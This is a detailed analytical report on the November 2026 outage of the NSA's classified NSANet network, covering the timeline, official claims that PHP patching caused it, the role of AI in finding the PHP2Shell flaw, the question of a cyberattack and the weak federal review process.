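None of the five main operators named a security patch as the cause of its outage. Three blamed some other kind of change, one blamed a software bug and one gave no cause.

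| Operator | Length of outage | Stated cause | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Just under 24 hours | Defect in a July fix for gateway servers, exposed by heavy load | Change |
| FAA | About 4 hours 45 minutes | Incompatible routers and a copper-to-fiber upgrade, according to L3Harris; no final finding by 1 December | Change |
| JPMorgan Chase | Part of Monday | Software bug in its own hardware system | Fault |
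| United Airlines | About 1 hour 40 minutes | None given | Unknown |
| Apple | Part of Tuesday | Internal update | Change |

Patching could still have contributed to some of these outages. Apple's update may have included security fixes, Chase's bug may have arrived with a patch, and United has ruled out very little. Companies often prefer not to discuss the details of their security work. Patching is a less likely cause for Microsoft and the FAA, which have published much more about their outages. Microsoft's fix might have addressed a vulnerability, but it came before the rush of patching that followed PHP2Shell. The FAA's outage came from installing and connecting equipment.

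It is hard to know how unusual five prominent failures in six days were without a count of similar failures in ordinary weeks. The FAA and United had both had comparable outages before. After the ground stop, reporters also had more reason to cover small failures and to list them together. A sign-in problem on a hotel website would probably have received little national attention a month earlier.

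## The NSA network outage of 17 to 20 November 2026

NSANet worked poorly or not at all from Tuesday, 17 November, until about the end of that week. On the first day the NSA gave reporters a three-sentence statement, which is the main on-the-record account of the disruption. Most other details come from officials and other insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Tuesday, 17 November

CNN broke the story on Tuesday morning. In *Highly classified US national security communications network goes down, sources say* (2026), Bertrand cited six people familiar with the matter who said the network was down. CNN's sources also said there was no evidence of a cyberattack and that the NSA had staggered work hours while it tried to understand the problem, according to Ornedo's *NSA’s Top-Secret Network Goes Dark Amid Cyber Chaos* (2026). The agency did not yet know how far the problem extended,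 according to Reuters' *Highly classified US national security communications network is down, CNN reports* (2026).

President Donald Trump was in the Philippines that day and was due in China on Wednesday to meet the leaders of China and Russia. A current and a former US official, both unnamed, told CNN that the outage would not stop the NSA from getting urgent intelligence to him. They said the government had several backup systems and alternative networks for reaching the president securely, according to Inquisitr's *NSA Net goes down, disrupting classified communications, CNN reports* (2026).

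Other news organizations soon had sources of their own, all of them unnamed:

- Multiple US officials said that the network had gone offline, according to CBS News' *NSA's classified internal network goes down, sources say* (2026). Two officials told CBS News that there was no evidence of a cyberattack as of noon.
- At 12:17 p.m. Eastern time, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, added that the outage might be linked to a series of software upgrades on the network.
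- The New York Times reported that the NSA had told employees to stagger their arrivals at headquarters, according to Xinhua's *Highly classified U.S. national security communications network goes down* (2026).

The same few people may have spoken to several reporters, so these stories may not be fully independent. But a defense official, also speaking anonymously, then confirmed the disruption of NSANet to the Associated Press, and the NSA acknowledged a problem by mid-afternoon. The agency said that it had "experienced temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that this had affected "some internal systems". It did not name NSANet or describe the scope. An early version of the Associated Press story, KSL's *Classified communications network at National Security Agency goes down, defense official says*, attributed the phrase "routine maintenance" to one US official,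 so the agency's explanation had reached reporters anonymously before it was on the record.

None of these accounts gives the hour the trouble began. The NSA opened late on Tuesday and staggered arrivals, so it must have known about the problem before most of its staff came in. The trouble may have begun weeks earlier. One unnamed person said that NSANet had been unstable for weeks and that employees were frustrated with it, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, a story for the cybersecurity news site The Record. If that is right, the network was already faltering before 17 November, when it became bad enough to change working hours at headquarters. This is a single source, but ordinary users would notice unreliable service.

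After first staggering arrivals, the NSA had closed its Fort Meade campus to most employees by the evening, according to unnamed sources in Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026). Late that night the agency sent non-essential personnel a "Code Gray" notification telling them to arrive at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. The Daily Mail, citing one source, also reported that NSA employees had received a warning of a "heightened security threat". Inquisitr repeated the claim but noted that it was unclear what the warning was about or whether it was linked to the outage.

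### Wednesday, 18 November

On Wednesday the NSA moved the 10 a.m. start to the afternoon. A source familiar with the situation told Matishak that the time could change again. The cafeteria and the Starbucks on campus stayed closed, probably because so few people were there.

The same source said the network was working by then. NSA leaders were still staggering arrivals because logging in strained the system more than anything else. The source guessed that full restoration might take another day or two. The NSA did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so everything known about the second day at Fort Meade comes from unnamed people.

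### Why logins can hold back a recovering network

A network's central servers do a lot of work when someone logs in. The employee's computer sends proof of identity to a server, which checks it and looks up what the employee may see. The computer then typically loads personal settings and connects to e-mail, chat, shared files and databases. Most of this happens in the first few minutes of the working day, so a thousand people logging in at once can burden the servers much more than a thousand people already at work.

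One of Matishak's unnamed sources said the staggered arrivals were meant to keep tens of thousands of people from signing in to the network at once. On an ordinary morning, people arrive at slightly different times, and many may still be logged in from the day before. After an outage, almost everyone has to log in again, and they all try as soon as they hear the network is back.

A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of logins matters. If 30,000 people, roughly the estimated number of NSANet users, try to log in within half an hour, the servers receive about 17 requests per second. If they can complete only 10 per second, the queue grows by nearly 7 people per second and reaches 12,000 after half an hour. Clearing it takes another 20 minutes, even if nobody else tries to log in. If the same 30,000 people spread their logins over three hours, the servers receive fewer than 3 requests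 per second and no lasting queue forms.

In practice the rush can be worse than this arithmetic suggests, because people and computers usually try again when they get no answer in time. The server may then spend time on abandoned requests while the repeated ones join the queue. A server that has just restarted is also slower at first, because it has to load data from storage that would normally already be in memory. Microsoft had a similar problem five days earlier, when waiting traffic overloaded its e-mail gateways as soon as they restarted.

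Servers can fail in this way even when all the connections between them are sound. On the morning of 11 September 2001, major news websites slowed significantly as people rushed to read about the attacks. According to the National Research Council's *The Network Experience*, the cause was the load on the sites' servers, not difficulty reaching them across the internet. One site estimated that its traffic doubled every 7 minutes for about 40 minutes, which would be a roughly fiftyfold increase.

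The NSA could not control how many people wanted to read the news, but it could stagger its staff's arrivals. Doing so lowers peak network use without new equipment, though the agency loses working hours. Closing most of the campus reduces peak use further. It would also have given technicians a quieter network on which to make and test repairs, although no source gave that as the reason for the closure.

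The login explanation accounts for a slow recovery but not for the original failure, because tens of thousands of people also log in to NSANet in normal times. Something must first have reduced the network's capacity. Officials blamed maintenance involving PHP.

### Restoration by Friday, 20 November

People familiar with the matter told DiMolfetta that the outage appeared to be over by late Friday morning (*Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, 2026). Matishak also reported that the NSA had returned to normal operations, and counted three days of disruption. Counting from Tuesday morning, that would put the end on Thursday evening or early on Friday, which fits the estimate Matishak's source gave on Wednesday.

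As in January 2000, the network came back in stages, with some users regaining access well before others, so the exact end of the outage is hard to determine. On Wednesday, one insider already described NSANet as working while most staff were still waiting for permission to come in.

### How badly the network failed

The accounts differ in how severe they make the failure sound. CNN's six sources described the network as "down", and CBS News and the Associated Press called it offline. Matishak wrote of "intermittent outages", and a source for Matishak's first story said the system was not completely shut down. The NSA called it a "temporary degradation", which is the only one of these descriptions given on the record.

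The descriptions contradict each other less than they seem to. An employee who cannot log in would say the network is down, while a technician who sees most of the servers running and connections coming and going would call it intermittent. The network's condition may also have changed during Tuesday, or it may have worked in some buildings and not in others. "Intermittent" is probably the most accurate word for the outage as a whole, because the agency kept asking people to come in at different times, which would have been pointless if nobody could use the network.

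"Temporary degradation" was accurate, but it made the outage sound milder than it was. The NSA used the past tense on Tuesday afternoon, as if the problem were over. Within hours it had closed its headquarters to most employees, and the disruption continued for about two more days. The statement also described the agency as a whole, and an agency with many systems can truthfully call itself degraded when one of its most important networks is barely usable.

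CNN's word was a little too strong if it meant that nothing worked, but CNN was right that the NSA had a serious problem with a highly classified network. The agency's actions that evening are better evidence of the problem than anyone's description of it.

### Effects on intelligence work

The NSA said on the record that its "mission-critical capabilities remain fully operational" and that it could still defend national security. It did not list those capabilities, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Matishak's unnamed source made a broader claim on Wednesday, saying that the outage had not impeded the agency's classified national security work.

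That is hard to accept in full. The New York Times had reported that a disruption of the network "would be a severe impediment", according to Xinhua. Matishak wrote on Tuesday, without giving a source, that the NSA's backup centers around the country would probably "pick up the slack" and keep collecting signals intelligence. They would not have needed to do so if Fort Meade had been working normally. Employees generally cannot take top secret work home, so those who had to stay away from the campus must have lost much of their working time. Most likely, the most urgent work continued and much ordinary work had to wait. No official has said publicly how many people lost time or what they would have been doing.

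The backups that officials mentioned serve different purposes. The NSA's statement referred to "multiple layers of redundancy", which usually means spare equipment, connections or sites that can take over when others fail. CNN's two officials described alternative networks for delivering intelligence to the president but did not name them. JWICS, the network that the US intelligence agencies share, would be an obvious candidate. A separate network can carry a finished warning to Air Force One, but it does not help an analyst at Fort Meade who needs a database on NSANet to write the warning.

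The backup centers could do more to replace that analyst if they had better access to NSANet than headquarters did. If the agency was relying on them, they probably had better access, but the public accounts cover only Fort Meade. Those accounts do not establish whether the NSA's other sites had trouble or whether the outage affected users in the other Five Eyes countries.

By every account, the outage was milder than the one in January 2000, which effectively prevented the agency from processing the data it collected, according to NSA (2000). None of the people who spoke to reporters in 2026 described a similar stoppage or a backlog of unread intercepts. The NSA's assurances are weak evidence that the outage was milder, because the agency would have had reason to give them either way, just as it had reason to keep the 2000 outage secret. The unnamed sources are somewhat better evidence,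 because several had just revealed a failure that the agency had not announced and had less reason to make it sound small.

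## What officials said caused the outage

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patches for PHP, and several unnamed sources told reporters the same. The NSA said only that the trouble arose during scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, and together they make PHP patching the most likely cause. It is less certain that the NSA was patching PHP2Shell, and there is little evidence that it was working in a hurry.

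### The NSA's statement

On 17 November the NSA published a three-sentence press release. The agency reported a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", gave assurances about its capabilities, and said it had designed its infrastructure to keep running "during planned maintenance or unexpected events". It did not name a network, mention PHP or patching, or identify a fault.

The agency probably meant that the maintenance caused the degradation, and most readers would assume so. But the word "during" would also be accurate if something unrelated had failed while technicians were at work.

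The assurance that the NSA had designed its systems with redundancy to keep them running during planned maintenance is hard to reconcile with a planned job that disrupted a major network for days. Either the backup arrangements also failed, or the work was riskier than the agency had planned for.

The Associated Press reported that evening that the NSA had given no further details about the cause or scope. The agency does not seem to have added any since. The next item on its news page is a joint statement of 2 December about advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

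### Clayton's interviews

Clayton gave two television interviews on 17 November. On CNBC, he discussed the whole week's outages. He said many organizations were patching because they knew their older systems had vulnerabilities and worked badly with newer ones. The Associated Press quoted him as saying that when operators take systems down and bring them back up, "there are things like this that happen". He did not mention PHP in the parts of the interview that news organizations quoted.

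Clayton was more specific on Fox Business, where he said that security patches following a PHP vulnerability had caused outages, including at the NSA (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). Matishak quotes him, apparently from the same interview, as saying that the patching had caused "some of these systems to not come back up" as expected. EconoTimes adds that some systems could not hand off their work to others.

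Clayton's explanation covered many institutions at once and was too broad. None of the five main operators with outages that week named a security patch as the cause. On the same day as Clayton's statement, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, told reporters that the outages were "different in their causation". Clayton came closer to Rubio's view on 18 November, when he told the House Homeland Security Committee that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to Matishak.

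His claim about the NSA deserves more trust than his claim about the other outages. He oversees the intelligence agencies and could ask the NSA directly, but he had no such authority over Apple or JPMorgan Chase. He did have a reason to prefer an explanation that would calm the public, though a failed patch is embarrassing for an agency that advises others on patching.

The explanation came quickly, which is a reason for some caution. On Tuesday morning CNN's sources said the NSA was still trying to understand the problem, and Fox Business published its story at 4:13 p.m. the same day. Engineers can sometimes find a cause that fast, especially when the trouble starts right after they make a change. But they can also blame the most recent change and later find that it only exposed an older fault. Clayton still treated such failures as normal on 22 November, when he told CNN's Dana Bash "That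 is going to happen", according to *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (Camp, 2026).

Clayton, who also chairs the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said on Fox Business that AI could scan systems "more quickly" and that people could therefore find more vulnerabilities, ABC News reported. He was speaking generally about why organizations have so much to patch, and he is not quoted as saying that AI found the flaw the NSA was fixing.

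### What unnamed sources said

CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites Clayton and multiple other sources for the claim that the outage stemmed from patching vulnerabilities in PHP. On 18 November a source familiar with the situation told Matishak that Clayton's remarks about PHP were correct. According to Semblen's *NSA internal classified network goes down*, an online comparison of news coverage, The Wall Street Journal cited a person familiar with the incident who said that the NSA had been updating software to patch the system.

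These people may have known the cause from their own work, or they may have been repeating what the director of national intelligence had said on television. The best sign of independent knowledge is DiMolfetta's story, published at 12:17 p.m. on 17 November, about four hours before Fox Business published its own. DiMolfetta's sources already thought the outage might be linked to a series of software upgrades. They did not mention PHP, so their account supports the claim that a software change caused the outage, but not the claim about which software.

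News organizations differed in how far they accepted the explanation. Fox Business wrote that Clayton had "specifically linked" the outage to PHP patching, but days later, when the network was back, Fox News wrote that "the precise cause has not been established". Both quotations come from The Stochastic Parrot's *NSA Net Restored After Nearly Four-Day Outage, Depending on Who's Counting* (2026), an automated comparison of coverage. Both statements are accurate, because an official named a cause but nobody has published the evidence for it.

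A source told Matishak that NSANet had been unstable for weeks before 17 November, which complicates the patching account. Semblen lists a New York Times report of the same instability, which may come from the same source. The NSA may have been installing PHP patches in stages since late October, with trouble at each stage. Or the network may have had some other weakness that the work of 17 November made worse. In that case the patch would have triggered the outage, and the older weakness would explain why it was so severe.

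### Senator Warner on AI and the pace of patching

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave AI a much larger role. In a statement on 17 November, he said AI was making it possible to find vulnerabilities "across enormous numbers of systems at unprecedented speed", which put companies and government agencies under great pressure to patch immediately, often all at once. He said this was putting "tremendous strain on systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change", according to the Associated Press.

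Warner argues that AI shortens the time it takes to find a flaw, and that everyone who runs the affected software must then patch it quickly because attackers can use AI too. Old systems, according to Warner, break when their operators change them so quickly and so often.

PHP2Shell illustrates the first two steps. AI helped researchers find working attacks quickly, and the NSA then told the whole government to patch immediately. Warner gave no evidence from an actual failure for the third step. He was speaking about all the recent outages, "from banks and major technology companies to critical government systems", and the operators' explanations mostly do not fit his account. Microsoft's faulty change was months old, and the FAA's network failed while a contractor was modernizing it.

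As vice chairman of the committee, Warner may have known more than he could say in public, and he had no partisan reason to support a Trump appointee's account. But he and Clayton may have got their information from the same officials, and Warner added that "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents". His statement is best read as a plausible account of a general problem that may or may not apply to NSANet.

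Administration officials gave a similar mix of explanations at the House hearing the next day. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that they blamed emerging AI capabilities, aging infrastructure, and an increase in patching and upgrades. These causes are so broad that almost any outage would fit at least one of them.

### Whether scheduled maintenance can include an urgent patch

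Scheduled maintenance is work that staff plan for a set time, and it may include installing patches. Emergency patching means installing a patch outside the normal schedule, with less testing than usual, because an attack seems likely soon. A single job cannot strictly be both, but staff can install the same patch as an emergency on one system and as scheduled work on another. For example, an organization might patch its public web servers within hours but wait to patch a closed network until the next maintenance window, a period it sets aside for work that could interrupt service.

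NSA technicians may have installed PHP patches in a planned maintenance window and then found that some systems did not restart properly. This is the simplest reading of the two accounts, since none of the officials described the work on NSANet as an emergency. The agency also knew of the trouble before most employees arrived on Tuesday, which would fit work done overnight, when few people need the network.

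"Routine" is harder to defend than "scheduled" as a description of the maintenance. If the NSA was installing the PHP2Shell patches, the work was not routine, even if the maintenance window was, because the agency had called those patches urgent. It may have chosen "routine" to reassure people, or it may have been describing its maintenance calendar without considering the work planned for that window.

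On a network with spare capacity, technicians usually update servers one at a time. They move a server's work to the others, patch, restart and check that server, then return its work before starting on the next. If all goes well, users notice nothing. Clayton described systems that did not come back up and systems that could not hand off their work. Either problem would interrupt this procedure.

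Losing even one or two servers can use up the spare capacity. Suppose four servers share the work equally, each running at 60% of its capacity. If one does not come back after patching, the other three run at 80%, which is tight but workable. If a second one fails, the remaining two would have to run at 120%, and users start to see errors and delays. Nobody has confirmed that this happened on NSANet, and Clayton was not speaking only about the NSA. But it would explain why insiders described the service as intermittent and why logins were such a burden afterward.

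### The gap of 27 days

PHP's developers released the PHP2Shell patches on 21 October, 27 days before CNN reported the outage. One day after the release, the internet security company Cloudflare had recorded millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*.

Twenty-seven days is a long time given the NSA's own advice to patch at once. But the attackers Cloudflare saw could not reach NSANet directly, so the NSA could reasonably have patched exposed systems first and spent longer testing the patches for a closed network.

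The gap makes it less likely that the NSA rushed the work, because a team with nearly four weeks can test a patch on spare machines before touching the real ones. But the NSA may have had much less time for the particular patch that failed. If PHP came inside a commercial product, the agency had to wait for the product's maker to adapt the fix. A patch that arrived in mid-November could have been rushed even though the flaw had been public since October.

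Old software might explain both the delay and the failure. The NSA warned in its advisory that PHP versions that are no longer supported "will not be compatible with patching", so anyone running one has to upgrade to a newer version. Upgrading is a bigger job than patching because programs written for the old version may need changes to work with the new one. Clayton's remarks about outdated systems that "don't work well with new systems" fit this possibility, although he was not talking specifically about PHP or the NSA then.

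The NSA may also have installed the patches well before 17 November. A delay between the change and the failure, like the one at Microsoft, would fit the reports of weeks of instability, but would fit less well with Clayton's account, in which systems failed to come back up after patching.

### Whether the flaw was PHP2Shell

The connection between the outage and PHP2Shell is inferred, mostly from timing. None of the officials quoted on the outage named PHP2Shell or gave its catalog numbers. Price and Claman refer to "a PHP vulnerability" and CBS News to "vulnerabilities". EconoTimes pointed out on 18 November that the NSA's statement did not tie the disruption to a specific patch.

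The inference is reasonable. The PHP2Shell release was the only major PHP emergency that autumn, and the NSA had publicly urged the government to deal with it. The fix was also more likely than an ordinary patch to break existing programs, because it changed code that many add-ons depend on.

According to Semblen, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that Clayton said the NSA was patching vulnerabilities discovered the previous month. That timing fits PHP2Shell, which became public in October, although researchers had reported it privately in August. However, the detail has passed through two summaries, and a journalist may have added the reference to the previous month.

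The other candidates are weaker. PHP had not yet released a patch for CVE-2026-115560, the flaw that became public two days after the emergency release, so the NSA could at most have been changing settings to protect against it. If the NSA was slow to update the network, it could also have been patching the other vulnerabilities that PHP's security team had published since July.

The NSA may have been fixing many flaws at once. A new version of PHP normally includes the fixes from earlier versions in the same branch. If NSA staff had skipped several versions before installing the October one, they would have made months of changes in a single step, and any of those changes could have broken something. Even if the NSA was patching PHP2Shell, an unrelated change could have caused the outage.

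Matishak reported on 18 November that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability. Nearly a month earlier, OpenAI and Calif had publicly described AI's part in finding PHP2Shell, so the source probably confirmed that the problem involved PHP without naming the flaw. Alternatively, Matishak may have meant that the credit for PHP2Shell was disputed, as it partly is.

### From an AI-found flaw to the outage

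The claim that hasty patching of a flaw found by AI brought down NSANet depends on five other claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Patching caused the outage | Clayton on the record, several unnamed sources, and the NSA's reference to maintenance | Strong |
| The patch was for PHP | Clayton, CBS News' sources and Matishak's source | Fairly strong |
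| The PHP flaw was PHP2Shell | Timing, the NSA's October advisory and a secondhand report of Clayton's words | Moderate |
| AI found PHP2Shell | Accounts by OpenAI, Calif, Wiz and the PHP Foundation | True in part |
| Haste caused the failure | Warner's general statement | Weak |

Clayton's explanation is workable if NSANet relied on PHP in either of two ways. PHP is used to build web pages, and employees reach many network services through such pages. If NSANet's login page, directory or main portal ran on PHP, a failure there could lock people out while every cable and router still worked. PHP can also be part of the control software in network and security devices, where a failure would affect the network more directly. The NSA has not confirmed that it uses PHP in any of these places.

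AI mainly helped prove that a known problem was dangerous, so the claim that "AI found PHP2Shell" needs qualification. That proof matters more to the outage than the discovery does, because PHP's developers produced the patch only after researchers showed them working attacks. Without AI, the NSA would probably not have had this patch to install in November, though someone might have found an attack by other means.

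The claim about haste is the weakest, and Warner's argument depends on it. It could mean at least two things. The NSA may have rushed its testing of a patch, or it may have tested each patch properly but installed so many at once that they interfered with each other. DiMolfetta's report of a series of upgrades fits the second slightly better. Nobody has described how the NSA tested the patches, and the agency called the work "routine". Patches also fail after careful testing, because a test system rarely has the same load, settings and old programs as the real one.

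Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 90% confident that patching caused the outage. If it did, the reader is 90% confident that the patch was for PHP, and if so, 85% confident that the flaw was PHP2Shell. The chance that all three are true is about 69%. If the reader then thinks there is a 40% chance that haste was to blame, the chance of the whole story falls to about 28%. These figures leave out how much credit AI deserves for finding the flaw, which is a matter of degree. On this estimate, PHP2Shell patching is the most likely explanation for the outage, but the fuller story of a rushed patch for a flaw found by AI is probably wrong.

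### The missing technical details

The public does not know which system failed. It could have been the servers that check logins, a web portal, a shared database or a device that directs traffic. A failed portal would inconvenience many people but leave the databases behind it intact, while a failed login service could keep everyone out of everything. The delays at login suggest that the login service was at least under strain during the recovery, but it may have been working normally until many users returned at once.

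No one has said exactly what the technicians changed. They might have installed one of the October versions of PHP or a patch from another company, or replaced a version of PHP too old to patch with a much newer one. It would also help to know when they began, because if they started in late October, the weeks of instability were probably connected to the same work.

The greatest puzzle is why the NSA could not undo the change quickly. Technicians normally keep a copy of the old version, so that if a patch fails they can put it back and restart the server. This often takes minutes or hours, yet NSANet had trouble for about three days. There are several possible reasons:

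- The technicians did not know at first which change was to blame, especially if they had made several in one night.
- The new software had altered stored data or settings in a way that the old version could not read.
- Restoring the old version would have brought back a dangerous flaw, and the NSA preferred a longer outage.
- The patch was easy to undo, but the restarted servers could not cope with so many people logging in.

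The last of these explanations has the most support, because Matishak's source said on Wednesday that the network was working and that logins were the main burden. It would explain the slow second and third days, but not why the network was still having problems throughout Tuesday.

Microsoft published answers to most of these questions about its own outage within eight days. The NSA has better reason to stay silent, because describing the software on NSANet could help an attacker. But the agency could still say whether staff had tested the patch and had a plan for undoing it without revealing much about the network. The NSA took twelve years to release its preliminary assessment of the January 2000 failure.

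## The question of an attack, and the government's response

US officials denied from the first day that an attack had caused the outages, and nobody has published evidence of one. An attack on NSANet is unlikely, but outsiders cannot check most of the government's case because the network is classified.

### Suspicion and denials

On 18 November Chuck Schumer, the Democratic minority leader in the Senate, said it was "too coincidental" for so many outages within days to be business as usual. He asked President Trump and Jay Clayton to form a red team of trained intelligence professionals to challenge the official view. Schumer wanted the team to report to Congress by 1 December, according to Matishak.

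Schumer argued from the timing alone and did not say an attack had happened. He was also lobbying his colleagues to make him majority leader after the midterm elections, so he had a reason to confront the administration. But the suspicion was not far-fetched, because attackers had been trying to exploit the PHP flaws for a month. There were also separate reports of cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, which Clayton declined to discuss in detail, according to *Trump Hands Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton a Second Job* (Faisal, 2026).

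Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already told reporters on 17 November that the outages were "completely unrelated" and that no criminal or foreign country was behind them, ABC News reported. Trump blamed system upgrades, according to Faisal. Clayton told CNBC "This is not a cyberattack", but on Fox Business the same day he was only "fairly confident".

Clayton was careful again when he testified to the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November. He said that the timing should raise questions, but that "based on what we know today" the outages were separate and were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. That wording does not rule out a lone criminal or a disgruntled employee. He probably did not mean to leave those possibilities open, because he and the other witnesses also denied any other nefarious activity, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony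 on cyber outages* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told the committee he was "98% confident" that adversaries had not hacked the systems, but he is not quoted explaining how he arrived at that number.

The administration had a strong interest in calming people. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) described panic buying at Costco and viral rumors of a coming blackout. Vice President JD Vance dropped out of a conference on 18 November to attend meetings about the outages, so the White House was taking them more seriously than its public reassurances might suggest.

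People with less reason to reassure the public reached similar conclusions. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat with access to classified briefings, said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems, not malicious activity" (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, wanted far more analysis of why so much was breaking at once, but wrote that what she was hearing did not contradict the official line that most of it came from "screwy updates".

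### Whether six outages in six days could be chance

Six prominent outages, including NSANet's, began between 12 and 17 November. How surprising that is depends on how often such outages normally happen, and there is no agreed count. The table shows how the answer changes with different hypothetical rates, assuming outages happen independently of each other.

| Average rate of prominent outages | Chance of six or more in a given six days | Chance of this happening at least once in a year |
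|---|---|---|
| One every 12 days | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| One every 6 days | 0.06% | 4% |
| One every 3 days | 1.7% | 64% |

The last column divides the year into consecutive six-day periods. Schumer could have noticed a cluster in any six days in a row, so a striking one is more likely than these figures suggest. The extra press attention that week may also have inflated the count of six.

Outages can also cluster because they share a harmless cause. If many organizations are hurrying to patch and upgrade their systems, the outage rate rises for all of them at once. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, reported that the witnesses at the House hearing tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching. This conflicts slightly with Rubio's description of the outages as "completely unrelated", although the same pressure could lead different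 operators to make separate mistakes. The operators' own explanations give only limited support to the idea of a shared cause.

Schumer's argument is also weak because the timing is evidence for an attack only if one attacker caused several of the outages. Of the possible attacks, that one fits the published explanations worst. The attacker would have had to exploit a months-old defect at Microsoft and a router installation in Arkansas within about a day of each other, and the companies would have had to mistake the results for their own errors. An attack on NSANet alone is easier to imagine, but the failures at Microsoft and the FAA would not be evidence for it.

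### What an attack would have left behind

An outage and an attack can look the same at first, according to the headline on the page for *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* (Brest, 2026). Users cannot log in either way, so investigators have to look at what happened on the servers before the failure.

An intruder usually leaves traces, such as logins at odd hours, programs that no administrator installed, or connections between computers that don't normally communicate. Investigators can also compare the software on a server with an approved copy. To get into NSANet, an attacker would have needed an insider, an infected USB drive or a patch that someone had tampered with before the NSA installed it.

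A spy inside NSANet would want to stay unnoticed, and an outage would lead thousands of people to look for the cause. The network was also working again within days and nobody has reported destroyed data, whereas a saboteur would want lasting damage. The hardest possibility to exclude is that a spy caused the outage by accident, for example if hidden software clashed with a new patch and crashed the server. This could look exactly like a failed patch to the technicians.

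Finding the fault is the best way to answer such doubts. If technicians install the same patch on a spare machine and that machine fails in the same way, the patch is enough to explain the outage without an attacker. The NSA has not said whether it has done such tests.

Within a day, officials can check whether the trouble started right after a change, search the logs for known attack tools, and find out whether intelligence agencies have picked up foreign hackers discussing an operation. Clayton described this kind of work on CNBC, saying that officials had asked about an attack among their first questions and had "looked very closely". They could not have examined every computer on a network with tens of thousands of users, so the evidence available on 17 November could justify "fairly confident" but hardly a flat denial.

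Outsiders can check accounts of the commercial outages more easily than accounts of the NSANet outage. Microsoft's customers can compare its timeline with their own records, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise publicly disputed the FAA's early account of the routers. NSANet has no customer or rival who can do the same, so outsiders can only judge whether the accounts agree with each other and whether the NSA behaved as they would expect.

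The NSA's behavior fits an accident better than an attack. The agency kept bringing employees back in staggered groups. If it had suspected an intruder, it would more likely have kept people off the network while it checked machines and replaced passwords. This is only moderate evidence, because an agency might act normally to avoid alerting a spy. Members of the congressional intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general could learn much more, since they can ask for classified logs and question the technicians.

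### The red team and the lack of a public review

Schumer's deadline of 1 December passed without any sign of a red team in later coverage by Hanson, Faisal and others, who also did not mention an inspector general's review or a hearing devoted to the NSA outage. The hearing of 18 November was the committee's annual session on threats to the country, and it also covered immigration enforcement and Mullin's trip to a football game.

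A red team could have worked in secret, and Congress could have received its findings in a classified briefing. But Schumer's design was flawed because he asked Clayton to help set up a group to challenge a conclusion that Clayton had already announced on television. The group would have needed the freedom to report directly to Congress.

As of 2 December, the NSA's news page, NSA (2026), still listed no technical account of the outage. The agency may well have written an internal report, as it did in 2000, without publishing it.

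The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Joe Biden created in 2021 to study serious cyber incidents and explain how to prevent more of them, could have reviewed the outages together. But the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese-linked hacking of US telephone networks, and has not announced replacements. According to Hanson, no federal agency has published an account that examines the November outages together.

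The old board might not have helped much with the NSANet outage. Its charter covered incidents that did serious harm, whether or not hackers were to blame, but none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it could review an incident only if the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA asked it to. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, had complained that the board lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest.

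Some members of Congress want a stronger replacement. On 17 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create an investigations board for cyber and AI incidents within CISA. In September Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, had proposed an independent board with subpoena power. Both bills went to committee and will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

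Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Hanson that investigators look into every plane crash thoroughly and share what they learn, but that software has no standing equivalent. The comparison with aviation works better for Microsoft and the FAA than for the NSA. Even a board with subpoena power would need investigators with the right clearances to study NSANet, and would probably have to keep much of its report secret.

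CISA was in a weak position to lead such work. It had lost staff in the previous year's budget cuts and had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office in early 2025, the Associated Press reported.

### Clayton's new post and his warning

On 19 November, while NSANet was still recovering, Sean Cairncross lost his post as national cyber director, the White House official who advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the government. The White House first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*. Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for the change because he thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Matishak noted the timing but did not report that the outages caused the dismissal.

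By 22 November the plan had changed. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Clayton would serve as acting director while Davies awaited Senate confirmation. According to *Jay Clayton to Act as National Cyber Director* (Political Wire, 2026), a White House official said strong support for Davies had persuaded Trump to nominate her for the permanent job instead of keeping her as acting director. In the meantime she would advise Clayton in the same office.

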